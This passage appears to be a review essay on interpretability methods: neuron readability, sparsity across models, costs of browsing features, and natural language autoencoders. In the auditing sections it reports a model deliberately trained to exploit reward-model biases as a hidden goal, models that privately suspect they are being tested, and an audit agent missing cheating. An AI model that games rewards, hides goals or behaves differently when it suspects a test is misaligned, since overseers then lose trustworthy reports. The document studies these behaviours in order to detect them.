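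The ablation result measures how many activations the model needs, so it would be the same even if every remaining neuron were unreadable. Average loss can also hide damage to rare behaviour. If removing the weak activations ruined the model's answers on one passage in a thousand, the average might barely change.

Tigges and colleagues then studied the circuits around each neuron: the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. This method defines a neuron's function without relying on whether its top examples look alike to a person. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

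AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. This is an easy test, because even an overly broad description can be enough to pass it. If a Colorado neuron were described as "western US states", the model could probably still tell its passages from random ones, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires in a passage about Utah.

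Such a score can also miss a neuron's rare responses. The paper includes a neuron that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. Suppose half the test passages activate this neuron and 2% of those are about tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could get every tornado passage wrong and lose just one percentage point of accuracy.

The simulation test is harder to pass. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. The score is

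recovery = (L_off − L_sim) / (L_off − L_best)

L_off is the loss with the neuron off, L_sim is the loss with the simulated activations, and L_best is the lowest loss that restoring the activations could achieve. The result was 73%. This is important evidence because many labels in earlier studies predicted when a neuron fired but failed to identify neurons that affected the answer. But it applies to strong activations and to one neuron at a time. If thousands of neurons were simulated together, the errors behind the missing 27% could add up or partly cancel.

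A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This rules out descriptions that only fit a few accidental examples. It is weaker evidence that a description covers everything that activates a neuron, because the text needs to contain only one of those things.

The paper also includes random-direction baselines, which matter because annotators had found random directions in BERT as coherent as its neurons. Readable neurons are evidence that a network is readable, but the stronger claim that neurons are its natural building blocks requires them to do better than other directions in the same activations. The 95% figure can't show this because it compares passages of text, not directions.

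Responding to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the results came from. People want interpretability largely to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post therefore suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes checking whether a neuron's description helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, a baseline that Goodfire's scores don't include.

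#### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at neurons from the other end. Their project was part of Anthropic's Fellows Program. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, w, to the model's running state, multiplied by its activation a:

contribution = a × w

The neuron can only push the model along w, or in the opposite direction when a is negative, however varied the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward "John". The two questions look unrelated on a dashboard of activating texts, and an automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

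Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the researchers measured something else. A neuron can have a readable output and still fire in so many situations that an observer can learn little about the text from its activation. The output may be more useful for predicting what a model is about to say, but detecting a topic requires the input. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained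 methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training.

#### More models, more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

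In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
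| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one minute per neuron, a person would need almost 4,800 hours to read descriptions of all 286,000 neurons behind one token. Most questions don't require reading them all, and the circuit for a particular answer may be much smaller, but the total is still a problem for anyone who hopes to understand everything a model does.

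The study also found that Goodfire's setup had made the model look sparser than it was. Besides the experts it chooses for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always active, and Goodfire left that one intact. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire reported. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model stayed within the same loss with 12% of them.

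A similar problem may affect how selective expert neurons appear. A component called the router decides which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons can look specialised because the router has already sorted the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. The study had not yet tested this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It also doesn't measure whether anyone can describe the neurons. A labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate is still to come.

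### How other researchers received the essay

Some readers were ecstatic. The OpenAI researcher known as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science and said it could help turn alignment into normal science. Several interpretability researchers disagreed, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their objections from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Potts, who had defended interpretability against sceptics the year before, said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the essay used the word "readable" too loosely.

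Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata is estimating how many neuron poles have a main job that people can identify, while Hilton is estimating how much of the model's computation anyone can explain, including how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

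Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. With that last point, he conceded much of what Hilton and Potts were objecting to. The companion paper and the Fellows study, which appeared after these comments, better answer the charge that the essay was only a hunch than the objection about combinations.

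### What corrected the mistake

The case gives some real support to defenders of browsing. Cammarata had noticed over the years that neurons became clearer whenever researchers improved their tools, so he suspected that the tools, rather than the network, were making neurons look tangled. Someone who had never spent much time with neurons would not have suspected this. The signal of structure that Olah and Jermyn describe also held up in a limited way, since the odd pattern of cats and cars did reflect something in the network, even though the 2020 explanation of it was probably wrong.

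Critics can point out that the mistake came from looking at neurons, and that many people looked at them for six more years without exposing it. Once researchers believed in superposition, they counted any neuron they couldn't understand as another example of it. They had little reason to re-examine the one circuit that had introduced the idea, or to ask why nobody had published a second. Recursive generalization could go unquestioned in the same way, since a researcher who expects every odd neuron to have a hidden pattern will usually find one.

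The correction also required more than looking at neurons. Cammarata's team changed how they made synthetic images, checked what suppressed each neuron, switched off parts of a circuit and retrained networks with fewer neurons. His time spent studying neurons seems to have guided these experiments, which is the role Leavitt and Morcos allow intuition. Some of the experiments were already possible in 2020. The researchers had sorted images by activation strength to check their curve detectors, and they could have shown the cat-and-car neuron a drawing of a V.

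## What browsing costs, and what changes when AI agents do it

Cammarata reinterpreted the 2020 examples after many months of studying neurons. Most researchers have far less time, so they need some idea of what a week of reading dashboards is likely to produce. Nobody seems to have measured this, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on.

### The odds of finding something rare

Suppose a fraction p of an SAE's features belongs to an interesting kind that nobody has described. The chance that a reader meets at least one of them in n random pages is

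1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

These figures are illustrative. If one feature in 1,000 is of this kind, a reader who opens 1,000 pages has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. If one in 10,000 is, the chance is about 10%. At two minutes a page, the session takes 33 hours. A 95% chance requires about 3/p pages, where p is the fraction of features of this kind, which takes 100 hours at the higher rate and 1,000 hours at the lower.

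The reader also has to recognise the feature among pages that only look interesting. If nearly all the features in the sample are meaningless and 1% of those look striking by accident, the session produces about ten false surprises. It also produces, on average, one real discovery if the kind of feature is common and 0.1 if it is rare. A striking page therefore has about a 1 in 11 chance of being a real discovery if the kind is common, and about 1 in 100 if it is rare. Testing all eleven striking pages at an hour each would add only a third to the length of the session, so readers who have time to browse can usually fit in the tests.

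A defender of browsing could object that the calculation counts only one kind of feature, while people who browse are open to any surprise. If there are fifty undiscovered kinds, each making up one feature in 10,000, then one page in 200 shows something new, and a 1,000-page session contains about five such pages. The value of browsing therefore depends heavily on how many kinds remain undiscovered, which nobody knows.

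### A deadline for curiosity

Google DeepMind's interpretability team deals with this uncertainty by limiting how long researchers explore. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team first recommends choosing settings that look useful for several reasons at once, often because they resemble something important about future AI systems. It is more sceptical of toy models and very small language models, where a researcher can easily spend months on a quirk that exists nowhere else. SAEs partly fit the recommendation, but so many people have studied them that the team expects more from newer subjects, such as models that reason in writing.

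Researchers then set a deadline. The DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Before the deadline, researchers can follow their curiosity without thinking about tasks, but at least once every few days they should stop and ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the deadline, they look for a task or prediction that their findings help with, ideally in conversation with someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they can extend the exploration once, for another fixed period. The team often advises less experienced researchers to start with a tentative task and reconsider it after a few days.

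The team lets researchers choose the task after seeing their results. This is convenient for exploration, but they can then pick a task that their idea happens to pass. Making a prediction about data they haven't looked at yet is safer.

One objection to a deadline is that it prevents the rare, large discoveries that justify exploring. In the illustration, two weeks of full-time reading covers about 2,400 pages, which gives a 21% chance of seeing a type of feature that accounts for one in 10,000. An extension of the same length raises the chance to 38%, so a researcher who follows the rules will probably still miss it.

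The team replies that persisting is easy compared with knowing which ideas deserve persistence. A researcher who spends many months on a difficult direction may eventually succeed or may waste that time. The team is also happy for people to treat the deadline as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see progress, and it accepts that some subjects need longer.

This reply works best for research in which partial results build up. Random browsing gives much less warning, because a reader who has seen 2,399 dull pages still can't tell what is on the next one. But if more than one in 800 of the SAE's features were of an interesting kind, the reader would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one in 2,400 pages. Two weeks without a find are therefore a good reason to stop expecting interesting features to be common, though they don't rule out a rare one.

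### When agents do the reading

AI agents can read every page of an SAE, so they can see the rare features along with the common ones. At Goodfire, agents already write descriptions of neurons and test them, and Cammarata's essay recommends running experiments "at agentic scale".

An AI agent that opens every page will also see every page that looks striking by accident. If 1% of pages did, an SAE with 65,000 features would produce about 650 false surprises. A person who spent an hour testing each one would need sixteen weeks, so agents would have to do most of the testing as well. Agents do have a clear advantage over people here, because software can log every page they open, which lets researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

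### Turning activations into text

Researchers can skip the dashboard with the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a collaboration with Anthropic that brought it to Neuronpedia.

Both of its language models are made from the model under study. One of them, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this description and gives a guess h′ at the activation. The verbalizer's reward is

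−‖h − h′‖²

so it learns to write descriptions that lead to closer guesses. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better guesses from the descriptions it gets. The overall score is the share of the variation in activations that the guesses capture, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

As with SAEs, the reward includes no measure of truth or readability. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had prompted Claude to read the text leading up to each activation and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". In later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage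 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

People can read the descriptions much as they browse features, without naming a concept in advance. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. The investigation began with a puzzling behaviour, but nobody had told the tool to look for Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of the right question if they had used a tool that only answers questions.

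#### Agents as auditors

The researchers also gave the tool to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which investigated the model from the 2025 hidden-goal challenge. That model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. From them it learned that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

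Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. An agent would typically ask for something like a recipe, notice chocolate in the answer, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations during that answer, and find a mention of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connected them.

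The result is impressive but depends on the set-up. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some information about the invented study. The text from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well with search alone, and adding the autoencoder didn't help. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

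One result suggests that agents can become attached to a theory too. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents with only the first-stage documents. Those with all the data seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, so they mostly searched the later data, although the invented study was in the first-stage documents.

### Useful descriptions full of false claims

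The descriptions contain many invented claims. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, quote Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about particular people or things and 24% for details. In one case, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

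The autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models are worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check each assertion in the descriptions against the text that the studied model had read. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the assertions, depending on the model. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell as the real name.

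These percentages don't directly measure mistakes about the model. A description might correctly report that the model expects the word "rabbit" next, even though "rabbit" appears nowhere in the text. But a wrong name for Jonn Hart is hard to explain this way.

The same descriptions were still useful. A language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Even a false detail can help with this, because a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still indicates the right subject. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies an activation, which an incorrect description can also do.

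Zhang and Turner ran a kind of null model for fluent text, testing how well an autoencoder can score when its claims are false. They trained one autoencoder normally on the small model Qwen2.5-7B and prepared another with summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The normal one reached a reconstruction score of 0.70. The other reached 0.68, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A good score is therefore almost no evidence that the claims are true. Even in the normal autoencoder, the share of claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training.

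This may be partly because both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on only the paragraph about that word, it still scored 0.67. The rest of a description may contribute little to the score, so training may do little to correct errors there.

Training removes useless statements much more reliably than false ones. In the preparation, Zhang and Turner also added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer dropped it after about an eighth of the final training stage. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

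Studies differ on whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in their Claude autoencoders. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tried rewarding the verbalizer for ruling out possible activations, even when this doesn't improve the single best guess. On Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions from 78% to 61% with little change in usefulness.

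### Whether fluent text lowers the risk

A dashboard's reader has to find the theme in twenty passages and may find the wrong one. An autoencoder supplies the theme, which makes this mistake less likely. However, a dashboard also shows real passages next to its label, so a reader who doubts the label can check them, while the autoencoder's description of an activation comes without such evidence.

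The reader can compare the description with the original text, which is how researchers know about the invented names. This comparison doesn't help check claims about what the model believes or intends, which matter most in an investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring words. Both habits are sensible because themes and recurring claims were more often true in their tests, but those tests covered only claims about the text.

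They also used interventions. When Opus 4.6 wrote the "rabbit" couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had studied, the descriptions again suggested a planned rhyme. The researchers edited one description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, this worked about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

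Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal link, but not that the description named the right mental state. The steering vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if the prompt included a statement that even numbers were penalised. This would happen whether the original activation represented a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer.

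The same problem affects the tool's best-known use, detecting when a model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test in writing. The share flagged generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it would also fall if the activations only tracked how artificial a prompt looked.

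The browsing formula also applies here, because each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would have at least one such description, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations, and treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. They recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

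The obvious inventions are a useful warning to a careful reader who has the original text. Someone who has just seen three wrong names for Jonn Hart is unlikely to accept the next sentence about the model's intentions. This protection could weaken as the method improves, because developers might remove the false names but leave equally false claims about the model's thoughts. The descriptions would then look more trustworthy than they are.

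People who see only a quoted sentence lack even this protection. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a description as the model's testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious one as proof of innocence. These readers matter more now that Lindsey cites a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" as one reason for his team's new priorities.

### Intuition without reading

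Agents could do some of the browsing with little loss, since a new kind of feature or a fault in an SAE is just as useful to know about whoever finds it. But if reading dashboards trains a researcher's judgment, a researcher who reads only the agent's summary won't get that training.

Researchers have to delegate some of the reading because there is so much text. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover whole transcripts much longer than this. They suggest that agents search, group and summarise the descriptions, which adds another layer of text between the researcher and the model.

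People still have to read enough to know whether the agents are right. Two of the Anthropic researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with their automated grader on 97% of them. The hard part was distinguishing descriptions of the model as being in a test from descriptions of a task like those found in tests. Grading by hand may be better practice than reading dashboards, because the reader has to commit to a judgment and then finds out where someone else disagrees.

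Reviewing only the cases that agents pick out would be a poor substitute, since the reader would never see what the agents overlooked. In AuditBench, an agent was shown features about competitive programming but missed the cheating. A researcher who regularly reads a random sample of the pages an agent dismissed has some chance of catching such a miss, and of learning what ordinary pages look like.

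### A session that can be wrong

A researcher who wants to browse can set up the session so that it exposes mistakes:

1. Fix the number of pages and a deadline, then draw the pages at random and log each one. On each page, read a random sample of the feature's activations before looking at the strongest.
2. Write down what the feature responds to before testing anything. Add a passage that should activate it, a similar passage that shouldn't, and a percentage for how confident you are.
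3. Give the written guess to a colleague or a language model that hasn't seen the page. Ask for twenty new passages, half of which should activate the feature, and count how many behave as predicted.
4. Have someone mix in pages from an SAE trained on a network with random weights, without marking them. If 12 of 300 real pages seem striking and so do 9 of 300 random-network pages, about nine of the twelve would probably have seemed striking even if the model had learned nothing.
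5. Predict what will change when you remove or amplify the feature, then make the same change with several random features.
6. Ask a colleague to spend the same number of hours on the question that came out of the session, using prompts, a linear probe and the model's written reasoning. If they reach the same answer sooner, use their method next time.

The confidence figures become useful after a few dozen guesses. If about 80% of the guesses marked "80%" pass their tests, the reader's sense of certainty is reliable. If the share of guesses that pass rises from month to month, the reader's judgment is probably improving.
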